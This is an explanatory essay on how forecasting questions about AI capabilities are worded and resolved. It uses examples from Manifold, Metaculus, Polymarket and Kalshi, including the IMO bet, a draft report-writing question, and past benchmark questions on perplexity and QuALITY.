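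Spending limits matter because a model can often score higher when more money is spent on each task. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives an example from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. One commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while a system that repeatedly refined its answers scored 54% at $30. The answer to a question about when AI will reach 50% therefore depends on whether the criteria allow spending $30 per task.

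Christiano set a time limit of 4.5 hours for each day's problems, the same as for the students. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a limit on hours barely restricts how much computing it uses. Tao compared this to putting the students in a machine where years pass during the exam. A limit in dollars covers parallel copies too, but the same amount buys more computing each year as prices fall, so the test becomes easier even if models don't improve. That is reasonable if the question is whether a client would choose the AI, but misleading if the question is about the model's own ability.

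### The ability, the test and the report

"By the end of 2025" can refer to when a capable system exists, when somebody tests it or when the result becomes public. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), traders on Manifold disagreed about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. One argued that it could, as long as it had not been trained on them. Another pointed to the words "built before the IMO" and bet 10,000 units of play money on no. A third warned that a model trained after a contest might have the problems and answers in its training data.

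Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest and a system built before it. But Yudkowsky's wording was "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano later wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late-2025 attempt at that year's problems, they "just weren't predicting the same event". Christiano would have given that version about 10% instead of 8%. Either man could trigger a yes, so the market could resolve on the looser reading.

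Christiano's definition of "built before the IMO" is a good model for other questions. The software must be written, the computers must exist and the settings must be chosen before the problems appear. If the company makes its attempt within a week of that, he assumes that it didn't adjust the system in the meantime, unless clear evidence shows that it did. He is more suspicious of later attempts.

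The publication date can change an outcome too. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result on a Saturday, and Google waited until Monday because the organisers had asked for a delay. A question that closed on Sunday would have counted only OpenAI's result. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* allowed a month after the contest for a reliable report. A question about long reports needs one deadline for submitting the system and a later one for publishing the results.

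### "Any task" and "most humans"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, predicted that before 2026, models would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. This became the Manifold question *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*. The title sets a lower standard because it compares models with typical workers rather than with any human.

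Traders on Manifold asked whether "any task" meant 90% of tasks, 99%, or so many that nobody on the site could find a counterexample. They also asked what a "computer task" was, and whether a model should get the instructions a person would get or months of prompt engineering. The market's creator ruled that scheduling a meeting by email counted as a computer task, but that a video call with the boss while pretending to be in the office did not. He planned to judge counterexamples himself. The market resolved "no" on 17 January 2026.

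If a single counterexample can settle the question, the outcome depends on how hard people look for one. If a model has a 99.9% chance of being able to do each of 1,000 kinds of task, independently of the others, the chance that it can do all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. The phrase "any human" causes a similar problem. A trader on Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks* gave the example of typing a best guess of the US President's current location, a task at which no model can beat a person standing next to the President.

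Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* defines its terms more carefully. "Most humans" means a majority of literate people aged 12 to 70 after an hour's training with an expert. Models get the best prompt anyone can find, but no external tools. Traders still asked whether "think of two numbers and add them" was a valid task.

This market's rules also leave a gap between yes and no. The answer is yes if there is a known task that most people can do and no model can, and no if at least one model can do every task that most people can. If one model fails only at anagrams and another only at sudoku, neither condition holds.

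To avoid these disputes, a question can replace "any task" with a percentage of a fixed sample, such as 95% of 200 tasks drawn at random from a stated list. It can replace "most humans" with the measured success rate of a named group. One of the two outcomes should be the default for every case the other doesn't cover.

### A draft question

The following question shows how these repairs fit together. It could be titled "Will an AI system write 10,000-word market research reports as well as experienced analysts by mid-2028?"

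| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Purpose.** The question is whether a client could use an AI system's report in place of an experienced analyst's. This purpose settles unclear rules but doesn't override clear ones. | Forecasters have no guide to an unforeseen case, or a resolver ignores the text |
| **System.** Any AI system may enter, including several models with tools, whether or not it is public. Organisers independent of its developer run it. | The rules exclude an unreleased model, or everyone has to trust the developer's account |
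| **Handover.** The developer hands over the finished system, with all its instructions, before the clients write their briefs. Nobody changes it afterwards. | The model trains on the test or gets hints for particular tasks |
| **Task.** Clients write 200 confidential briefs for reports of 9,000 to 11,000 words, each about 40 hours' work for an analyst. | The model copies a published report, or the tasks are too easy |
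| **Analysts.** Market analysts with at least five years' experience write the competing reports under supervision and without AI. Each writes at most four and earns a bonus for every win. | The human standard is weak, or one unusual writer decides the result |
| **Drafts.** The system submits one report per brief. It may compare its own drafts, but no person chooses or edits them. | A person picks the best of many attempts |
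| **Sources.** Both sides may use the web and the same databases. Neither may consult other people. | The system can't do research, or it hires someone who can |
| **Budget.** The computing for each report, including discarded drafts, may cost no more than the analyst's fee. | The system wins at a price no client would pay |
| **Judges.** Three experienced buyers of market research read each pair in the same plain layout, without knowing who wrote which. Each has to choose the more useful report. | Judges react to formatting or to the word "AI", or declare ties |
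| **Threshold.** The system passes if at least two judges choose its report for at least 100 of the 200 briefs. A report it fails to deliver counts as a loss. | People disagree about "as well as", or organisers leave out failed attempts |
| **Tests.** Only the first test that organisers publicly register in 2027 and the first in 2028 count, with one system in each. A registered test without published results is a failure. | Companies repeat the test until they are lucky, or hide bad results |
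| **Deadlines.** The handover is by 30 June 2028, and the results are public by 31 December 2028. | Forecasters confuse the date of the ability with that of the report |
| **Fallback.** The answer is yes if either test succeeds. Otherwise it is no if the 2028 test fails. If there is no 2028 test and no earlier success, the question is annulled. | "No" means only that nobody paid for a test |

The limit on the number of tests matters because a system can sometimes pass by luck. A system with a true win rate of 43% would pass a single test about 3% of the time. Its chance of passing at least one test would be about 5% with two tests and about 40% with 20.

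The greatest weakness of this question is its cost. The analysts would work 8,000 hours, which would cost about $430,000 at the hourly pay implied by GDPval's figures, before bonuses and judges' fees. Quite possibly nobody would run the test. The question would then be annulled, so a lack of money would not be counted as a lack of ability, but the forecasts would go unscored. Annulment also makes the forecast conditional on the test being run. Developers are more likely to enter a system they expect to win, so the chance of a yes if the test is run may be higher than the chance that a typical leading system would pass.

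The possibility of annulment can also affect how traders behave. A comment on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* describes traders who notice an ambiguity and bet on the side that pays more instead of asking about it. If the creator rules against them, they can argue for an annulment and get their money back. The draft therefore annuls the question only if there is no 2028 test and no earlier success, not whenever people disagree about the wording.

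### What long criteria cost

Each clause in the draft closes a loophole, but many forecasters will read only the title. Christiano's clarifications for the Olympiad market run to more than 1,000 words, and he says three times that he doubts any of this will come up. He posted them as a comment on the market, so a trader could easily have missed the rule that mattered.

Strict rules can also exclude the event that the question is about. *IMOAI*, a contract on the US prediction exchange Kalshi, pays out only if an AI wins the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize. When Yudkowsky made his forecast, he understood that the Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the question resolve no even if the ability existed. Polymarket also named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its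 resolution source. According to Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a record of that market's trades, "yes" shares later sold for 0.1 cents, although two systems had reached the gold threshold.

The 2026 version kept the same source. That July, AI systems got perfect scores on the Olympiad problems, but Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* still showed only a 15% to 22% chance. A reader who saw just the title and the price would have badly misjudged the state of AI mathematics.

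Precise definitions don't help if nobody can establish the facts. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B danced. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument (Steptoe, *It's Not on the House*), but it was unclear whether she had sung. Polymarket resolved its market yes, while Kalshi paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no (Fortune, 2026).

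Question writers can look for such problems before anyone forecasts. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents check 14,073 machine-written questions for ambiguity, quality and whether another agent could resolve them. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions. Outside forecasters still rejected 12 of a sample of 149 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In a separate sample of 100, a human expert found three that needed annulling because the required data wasn't available. For two of them, the permitted sources had never published such data. Question writers should therefore check that the named source publishes the needed result, as well as asking a model to find loopholes in the wording.

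Pfau suggested that Manifold let users vote on whether a question is well defined, or give a badge to authors who have answered every request for clarification. He thought halving the rate of ambiguity in AI questions would be quite easy, but getting it down to 5% would be hard.

An author can also publish a short version of the question beside the strict one. The short version might be "Will experienced clients find an AI system's market reports as useful as an analyst's by mid-2028?", with a named panel deciding the answer. If forecasters gave it 80% and the strict version 50%, much of their doubt about the strict version would concern its conditions, such as the budget or the ban on human editing. Further questions that each relax one condition would show which condition matters most.

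## Who decides the outcome, and what happened to past questions

Somebody has to apply the criteria, however careful they are. A question's author can decide the outcome personally or leave it to a leaderboard, a published paper, the platform's staff, a panel or a vote. This choice matters as much as the wording. Several well-known questions about language models ended with results that reflected the resolution source more than the models.

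### Ways of deciding

| What decides | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A leaderboard | Almost nothing | Nobody submits new models, or the operator changes the scale |
| A published paper | Nothing, if researchers want the result anyway | Nobody runs the test, or the paper has several figures that fit the question |
| The question's author | A few hours | The author changes the rule, loses interest or has a stake |
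| Platform staff | Minutes to hours per question | Staff fall behind or lack expert knowledge |
| A panel | The members' fees | Members drop out or disagree about the standard |
| A vote of token holders | A deposit and the voters' time | A few large holders decide, perhaps with money on the outcome |
| A commissioned test | From a few dollars to hundreds of thousands | Nobody pays for it |

Authors know best what they meant to ask, and they can rule on cases the text doesn't cover. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* relies heavily on its author's judgment. If nobody publishes a test, the market resolves to the author's probability that an existing AI could succeed after four months of work by one engineer. If that probability were 60%, a "yes" share would pay 60% of its full value. This avoids an annulment, but traders then have to forecast one person's opinion.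 The author promised not to bet. Metaculus annulled a similar question, about when an AI would forecast better than the people on its site, and 185 forecasters went unscored.

Platform staff have no personal stake in the outcome, but they have many questions to settle and can resolve them late. For example, Metaculus asked what the record on the One Billion Word benchmark would be on 14 January 2022, and resolved the question more than two months after that date.

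A panel, which some question writers call a resolution council, can settle questions that no public source answers. It could decide when an AI first writes a paper good enough for a respected humanities journal, without waiting for a journal to accept one. Adding members helps if they make different mistakes, but not if they all misread the question in the same way. If each member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

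Polymarket leaves disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the outcome becomes final if nobody challenges it within a short period. If a dispute continues, the holders vote, with one vote per token. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of their tokens, so holders have an incentive to vote as they expect others to, even if another reading is correct. Large holders can also bet on the market they are voting on. In March 2025, a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved yes before the two countries had signed one, and a single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. A token vote is a poor way to settle a question about the quality of writing, because holders can check a news report but are unlikely to read 200 pairs of market studies.

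### The market on 1-to-4-hour tasks

The small Manifold market *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* shows how an author can keep a question usable after its source changes. The market was to resolve yes if less than a year passed between an AI succeeding at more than half of tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes and an AI doing the same for tasks of 1 to 4 hours. The author planned to rely on reports from OpenAI, METR or another large AI organisation.

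METR then switched from reporting success rates for ranges of task length to reporting time horizons. In September 2025, the author proposed using a 50% horizon of 30 minutes in place of the 15–60 minute range and one of 2 hours in place of the 1–4 hour range, because these are the geometric means of each range's limits (√(15 × 60) = 30 minutes and √(1 × 4) = 2 hours). Under this substitution, the measured period began in October 2024 with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ended in August 2025 with GPT-5. The author invited objections and resolved the market yes on 3 September.

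The substitution is reasonable. METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at exactly half of the tasks between 15 and 60 minutes if their lengths are spread evenly on that scale. The author accepted Claude as the starting point, although its horizon was 29 minutes and the new rule required 30. This didn't affect the outcome, because starting with the next model to pass 30 minutes would only have shortened the gap.

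The exact thresholds mattered little. Two hours is four times 30 minutes, so the market depended on whether the horizon would double twice within a year, which requires a doubling time under six months. At 4.3 months per doubling, the answer is yes for any pair of thresholds a factor of four apart, though it would have been no at the seven months METR first estimated for the long-run trend. An author who replaces a measure can likewise check whether other reasonable substitutes give the same answer. If they do, traders have little reason to object.

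### Markets on the "best" model

Markets that use the Text Arena to decide which company has the best AI model don't have to run their own evaluation. But Arena publishes more than one version of its public-vote ranking, and the versions can rank models differently.

Voters tend to prefer longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold text. Arena's style adjustment estimates how much of a model's success comes from these features and removes it. In simplified form, it adds a term to the formula behind the ratings:

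P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w × (x_A − x_B))

Here s is a model's strength, x measures a feature such as the length of its answer, and w is the weight voters give to that feature. The adjusted ranking uses only s. Suppose A is 20 points ahead of B without the adjustment, but its longer answers are worth 35 points. With the adjustment, A is 15 points behind, so the same votes put A first in one ranking and B first in the other.

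Arena introduced the adjustment as an option in 2024 and made it the default in 2025. A market that named only "the top model on the leaderboard" would therefore have changed its meaning while people were trading. Polymarket avoided this by stating in its rules whether the adjustment had to be on or off. Some of its rules also awarded ties to the company whose name comes first alphabetically, which favours Anthropic over Google and xAI. The adjusted ranking is more relevant to a question about reports of a fixed length and layout, though judging how long a text should be is part of writing well.

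Traders can also disagree about which model earned the score. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it. A market that settles by company name would count the tuned version, even though customers couldn't use it.

### The record of past questions

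The table shows six Metaculus questions about language models. Lower numbers are better for the perplexity questions, but higher numbers are better for QuALITY, a reading test.

| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best perplexity on the Penn Treebank in 2019 | 33 | 39.6 | 50.1 | The result left out methods that gave better scores |
| Best perplexity on the Penn Treebank by the end of 2024 | 18 | 19.9 | Annulled | Uncertain, but researchers had stopped reporting new records |
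| Best perplexity on WikiText-103, February 2023 | 26 | 15.5 | 14.8 | Slightly more progress than expected |
| Best perplexity on One Billion Word, February 2023 | 36 | 21 | 20.3 | Slightly more progress than expected |
| Best score on the hard subset of QuALITY by January 2025 | 36 | 80.6 | 69.7 | Few submissions |
| Date of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | 5 | July 2031 | Ambiguous | The contest had probably ended before the question opened |

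**Penn Treebank, 2019.** Forecasters did badly on Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019* (2019). Their baseline score was −85, worse than if they had spread their probability evenly over the whole range. The result of 50.1 matches a figure from Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019), in *Mogrifier LSTM*, to the decimal. But their paper gives four test scores for the new design: 51.0, 50.1, 45.0 and 44.8. The two lower scores use dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps adjusting itself to the test text as it reads. Models with extra training data did better still, according to a surviving copy of the table from Papers with Code. The answer therefore depended on what counted:

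| What counts | Best result of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Extra training data allowed | 31.3 |
| No extra data, dynamic evaluation allowed | 44.8 |
| Neither allowed | 50.1 |

Whoever resolved the question apparently allowed neither extra data nor dynamic evaluation. The middle half of the forecast, from 35.5 to 44.3, included none of these three numbers. Forecasters may have disagreed about the rules, but if they assumed the strictest version, they were also too optimistic. Before the new paper, the best single model without either aid had scored 52.0, so reaching 39.6 would have taken more than six times the improvement that occurred.

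**Penn Treebank, 2024.** The later question had the opposite problem. Three quarters of the forecast lay below 20.4, so most forecasters evidently treated GPT-3's 20.5 as the record to beat. No later model in the Papers with Code table beats it, and the most recent entry, from November 2023, has a worse score of 47.31. Going by the table, the literal answer would have been 20.5, and forecasters who expected almost no change would have done well, but Metaculus annulled the question. One possible reason is that developers no longer published this score for their best models, so nobody could tell what the best score was, though the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

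The forecasts for WikiText-103 and One Billion Word were close, and the rules probably helped. Both questions excluded models with extra training data, which limited the competition to designs that researchers regularly published. The two-year wait was also short enough for the benchmarks to stay in use. However, the One Billion Word results seem inconsistent, because Metaculus recorded a best score of 20.25 for January 2022 but a worse one, 20.32, for February 2023 (lower is better). This may be because only the later question's title excludes extra training data.

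Longer-running questions worked less well. In 2020, Metaculus asked what the best WikiText-103 perplexity would be on several dates. Two of these questions have results, 15.8 and 14.8. A third, with a median forecast of 9.14, had no result after forecasting closed in February 2025.

The **Loebner Prize** was an annual chatbot contest with a silver medal for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person. Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) on 24 September 2021 and closed it as ambiguous 33 days later. The last contest, in 2019, had members of the public in place of the usual judging panel and no human competitors. By 2020 the prize was reportedly defunct, which is very probably why the question failed. The question's author could have checked the prize's status in a few minutes.

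After the Loebner Prize ended, another forecasting question still required a test equivalent to its silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to reconstruct the format from an archived web page, and assumed that the question meant the older contests with judges. Another question that depended on a contest, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018), also resolved as ambiguous, after 77 people had forecast.

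A larger set of questions gives some idea of how common such problems are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019 and offered prizes for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that Metaculus had resolved 69 of them unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were not yet due, because they ran for more than six years. Prieto also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The 2019 Penn Treebank result and the QuALITY result appear to show the reverse because the official numbers left out better results or models that nobody had submitted.

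### QuALITY

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a multiple-choice test of whether a reader has understood a long text. It uses short stories, magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average about 5,000 tokens and take roughly 25 minutes to read, and models of the time typically couldn't process a whole text.

The researchers hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching. Each writer read a text and wrote ten questions with four possible answers. Two groups then checked the questions:

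- Five people answered each question under time pressure. They saw the question first, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to choose. If most of them got it wrong, the question went into the hard subset, and the writer earned a bonus.
- Three to five others read the whole text and answered without a time limit. The researchers kept a question only if most of these readers considered it clear and most chose the same answer.

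This left 6,737 questions, half of them hard. At $9.10 each, including the cost of rejected questions, the test cost about $61,000. The timed check makes sure that a keyword search rarely finds the answer to a hard question. A model can still guess from general knowledge, and one that saw the questions without the texts got 38% of the hard ones right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The majority vote of three readers was correct on 93.5% of a sample of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard questions in it. These figures overstate how well one person does. If readers made mistakes independently, individual accuracy of about 80% would produce a majority score of 89%. Readers probably tend to get the same questions wrong, in which case individual accuracy is above 80%.

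elifland (2022), in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, asked Metaculus forecasters about a score that subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank:

score = 100 × (correct − wrong / 3) / questions

Random guessing earns zero on average. The forecast of 80.6 corresponds to answering 85.5% of the hard questions correctly and leaving none blank, which is a little below the human result. NYU MLL's official leaderboard, *QuALITY*, shows how the record changed over time.

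| Date | System | Hard questions correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | The researchers' best model | 46.1% | 28.1 |
| May 2022 | CoLISA | 54.7% | 39.6 |
| June 2023 | RAPTOR with GPT-4 | 76.2% | 69.3 |
| September 2024 | RAPTOR with GPT-4o | 77.3% | 69.7 |
| | People, majority of three | 89.1% | 85.4 |

The record rose by 30 points in about a year and then by 0.4 points in 15 months. The last step amounts to about 11 more correct answers out of 1,044. (The score rose less than the accuracy because the GPT-4 system had left some questions blank.)

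Models kept improving after June 2023, but a lack of entries from leading developers can explain the flat line. Apart from human readers, the leaderboard has 15 ranked entries. Eight are the researchers' own from 2021, two are anonymous baselines, and five come from named outside groups. None comes from a leading AI company. The test answers are secret, so a developer can't get a ranked score without submitting. The researchers themselves added one result from Anthropic and Surge AI, but left it unranked because it covered only the development questions, whose answers are public.

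The two best entries also made little use of what newer models could do. RAPTOR, a retrieval system, picks out passages and summaries for the model to read. GPT-4o didn't need this because it could take in far more than 5,000 tokens. An anonymous entry that gave a long context to GPT-3.5, a weaker model, got 64.3% of the hard questions right. Nobody submitted a long-context entry using GPT-4o or another leading model of 2024.

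The result of 69.7 therefore shows that a system based on GPT-4o could score at least that much, but it is weak evidence of what the best model could score on 1 January 2025. A better attempt might still have fallen short of 80.6, which required about 86 more correct answers. Testing this would have cost roughly $30 at GPT-4o's prices in late 2024, since giving a model the full text for each of the 2,128 test questions takes around 12 million tokens.

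Two questions that are still open have the same problem. Forecasters gave a median of 97 for the one ending in 2030 and 98.2 for the one ending in 2040, but if nobody submits another model, a literal resolution would still be 69.7. A very high score may also be impossible because readers considered only 98.5% of the test questions clear and answerable.

### How often resolutions are wrong

A resolver can also get the answer wrong when the source is sound. Bosse and colleagues measured this for the 1,499 questions their AI agents wrote. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, decided the 131 cases where they disagreed. A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions.

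| Problem | Cases in 100 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question needed annulling | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| The agents resolved it wrongly | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimates are higher than the raw counts because the researchers first assumed that every rate was equally likely, which turns k cases in n into (k + 1) / (n + 2). The first interval includes Metaculus's 8% annulment rate, so the agents may not have written better questions than people do. The agents' questions also concerned news events a few months away, and a question about writing has more time to go wrong if it stays open for years.

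Of the four wrong resolutions, one was a yes that should have been no, one was a no that should have been yes, and two were answers to questions that should have been annulled. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have annulled any question, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. They also had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with confirming that something hadn't happened when no newspaper would have reported it, as is often the case with the claim that no AI system has passed a given test.

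Small error rates matter most for unlikely events. If the true chance of an event is p and the resolver gets a share e of answers wrong in either direction, the chance of a recorded yes is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With p = 1% and e = 2%, this is about 3%, and two thirds of the recorded yeses would be mistakes. The human expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. That comes to about 325 hours for all 1,499 questions, but 13 minutes is little time to spend carefully checking a single question that hundreds of people have forecast.

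### Safeguards

Papers with Code closed in July 2025, so any question that relied on it alone lost its source. Criteria can name a second source and say when it takes over, for example after six months without a new leaderboard entry. For QuALITY, the fallback could be the development set, which has 1,065 hard questions. Its answers are public, so the resolver would need to check whether a model had seen them in training.

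The question's author can fund a test by setting money aside when the question opens and naming someone to run it on the deadline. The criteria should say how that person chooses the models, such as by taking the top three in a named ranking on a given day. This is easy to arrange for a benchmark that costs $30 to run. Comparing models' long reports with professionals' work costs thousands of times as much, so the author should find a sponsor for that before anyone forecasts.

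The criteria should name a panel with an odd number of members and at least two substitutes, and bar all of them from betting. Before forecasting begins, the members can grade a few sample texts and publish their verdicts with reasons. Forecasters then know what "as good as a professional" means to the people who will decide, and a substitute who joins five years later can apply the same standard.

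An annulment rule should list the circumstances in which the question closes without an outcome. For the Loebner question, it could have read: "If the contest does not take place for two years in a row, a test in the same format by another organiser counts. If there is none by the closing date, the question is annulled." The question writer should also confirm on the opening day that the contest still exists.

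## What a forecast on such a question tells the reader

Suppose forecasters give a 36% chance that an AI system will pass a test of report writing by 2028. This doesn't mean there is a 36% chance that AI will be able to write such reports by then. The question resolves yes only if the ability exists and somebody demonstrates it in the way the criteria require:

P(yes) = P(ability) × P(demonstration | ability)

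The probability of a yes is the chance that the ability exists multiplied by the chance that, if it does, someone runs the test, the system passes and the result comes out in time. If the ability has a 90% chance of existing and the demonstration a 40% chance of following, the chance of a yes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. A reader who sees only the 36% has to divide it by an assumed chance of a demonstration to estimate the chance that the ability exists, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

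| Assumed chance of a demonstration | Implied chance of the ability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% |

The gap between the chance that AI can do a task and the chance that a test demonstrates it grows with the length of the task, because long tests cost more and take longer to organise. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of being able to write half-hour reports by the deadline and an 80% chance of being able to write 40-hour ones. Suppose also that, if AI has the ability, the chance that a test demonstrates it in time is 95% for the short reports but only 20% for the long ones. The forecasts would then be 90% and 16%, and most of that difference comes from whether anyone will pay for a test.

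A yes can also be false, for example if a system passes by luck or a person secretly helps it. Like a resolver's errors, this matters most when a true yes is unlikely. If the chance of a false yes is 5% when the ability is missing, the 36% rises only to 36.5%. But if the ability has a 10% chance of existing, the total chance of a yes is 4% + 4.5% = 8.5%, and more than half of that is the chance of a false yes.

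A forecast can differ greatly from a belief about AI's ability, as a question about mathematics shows. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, recognises a solution no sooner than two years after its publication.

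In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule let him forecast 2% for 2027, although he gave 40% for 2030. If an AI system published a correct solution in 2026, the institute couldn't recognise it before 2028, so the answer for 2027 would still be no. Mayland's 2% is therefore not his estimate of the chance that AI could do the mathematics by 2027.

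### Reading a forecast date

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* once had a median of 21 October 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 25 December 2025 and 30 March 2032, and 2% after 2200. The median is the date by which forecasters consider the event as likely as not to have happened. It isn't the most likely date, and it needn't be in the middle of the range. Here the range extended 53 months after the median but only 22 months before it. The 2% after 2200 combines the chance that the ability will never exist with the chance that nobody will ever run the tests.

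A date forecast should move later as time passes without the event. Forecasters had placed a quarter of their probability before 25 December 2025, but the question was still open in mid-2026. If they had learned nothing else, they should have removed that quarter and rescaled the rest. The new median would then be the old 62.5th percentile, which has half of the remaining 75% before it and probably falls around the start of 2030. Instead, Metaculus showed a median of June 2028 in about June 2026 and September 2027 about a month later. Although the median was almost back where it had started, forecasters had become considerably more optimistic about the pace of progress.

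When a question is still open after its median forecast date has passed, as with Barnett's question about human-level output, readers have reason not to treat that date as a current estimate.

Some published dates also come with a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. LEAP's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals on most of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. But the experts gave that date on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which they gave an 80% chance. The chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The unconditional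 median is the date by which the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so that date is around 2057. (This is approximate, since it combines the medians of two sets of answers.)

### Why Manifold's AGI date jumped

Manifold's market *AGI When?* displays the "expected" year in which an AI will pass a long, adversarial Turing test, and that year has changed a great deal. Total trading in a market can only rise, so readings of the year can be put in order by the trading total at the time of each one.

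| Total trading, in play money | Expected year |
|---|---|
| 650,000 | 2032 |
| 970,000 | 2031 |
| 980,000 | 2034 |
| About 1.1 million, probably before February 2026 | 2046 |
| About 1.1 million, February 2026 or later | 2036 and 2038 |

The expected year is a probability-weighted average, not a median. One trader noticed that the market showed an expected year of 2031 even though it put a 62% chance on 2025 to 2029, which means the median was 2029 at the latest. The remaining 38% was on later years, which averaged about 2037 and pulled the expected year up. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that no AI ever passes.

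Even so, a displayed year of 2046 requires an extreme distribution. Moving 10 percentage points from 2027 to 2049 raises the average by only 2.2 years. If all the probability were on those two years, 86% of it would have to be on 2049 to produce an average of 2046. Traders as a group are unlikely to have adopted this view and then largely abandoned it.

A more likely cause is a few trades that nobody quickly reversed. A trader on an earlier version of *AGI When?* complained that one person could swing the date significantly, and that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044. Total trading rose by only about an eighth between the readings of 2034 and 2046. Confirming this explanation would require the record of individual trades.

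Doubts about the test may explain part of the slower drift from 2031 to 2036 or 2038. In February 2026 a trader on *AGI When?* sold shares because a yes required someone to bother with the test and to build a model that would pretend to be human. The trader expected these requirements to delay the answer by years and said they were separate from AGI. A sale like this moves the forecast date later even if the seller thinks AI is progressing quickly.

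### Small crowds and distant rewards

Many questions about machine writing have very few forecasters, and several described earlier had between 11 and 36. The annulled Penn Treebank question had 18. With 18 independent forecasters, a 95% interval for the median answer of a large crowd of similar people runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, which can cover many years. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which concerns the Millennium problems, had 17 forecasters and a median of December 2035, but the middle half of the probability ran from before 2030 to August 2045.

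People also have little reason to work on a forecast that nobody will score for decades. A trader who pays 90 cents for a share that will be worth a dollar in 2049 earns 11% over 23 years, or less than 0.5% a year, even if the outcome is certain. The trader has better uses for the money, so a mistaken price for a distant year can last. Traders still have some incentive to correct it because they can sell early if the price moves towards the correct value, but this makes the market partly a forecast of other traders' opinions.

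### The wording or the title

Forecasters may answer the question in the title instead of the one in the criteria. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires a single system that can pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. An earlier version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which suggests something much more impressive than a system that passes those four tests.

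In online discussions of the forecast, one person asked how many forecasters had read these detailed criteria. Another thought most Metaculus regulars were used to checking how criteria depart from their intent. A third expected forecasters to give the exact criteria a lot of weight, and therefore objected to reports that quoted the date as a forecast of AGI in the ordinary sense. If forecasters follow the criteria, the date is precise but concerns only a pronoun test, an exam, a game and a chat. A date based on the question's title is closer to what readers want to know, but each forecaster may have a different idea of AGI.

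Nobody has measured how common each habit is, and it probably varies by platform. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* concerns a harder Metaculus question. Seven traders there gave a 76% chance that the system that eventually meets that question's criteria won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

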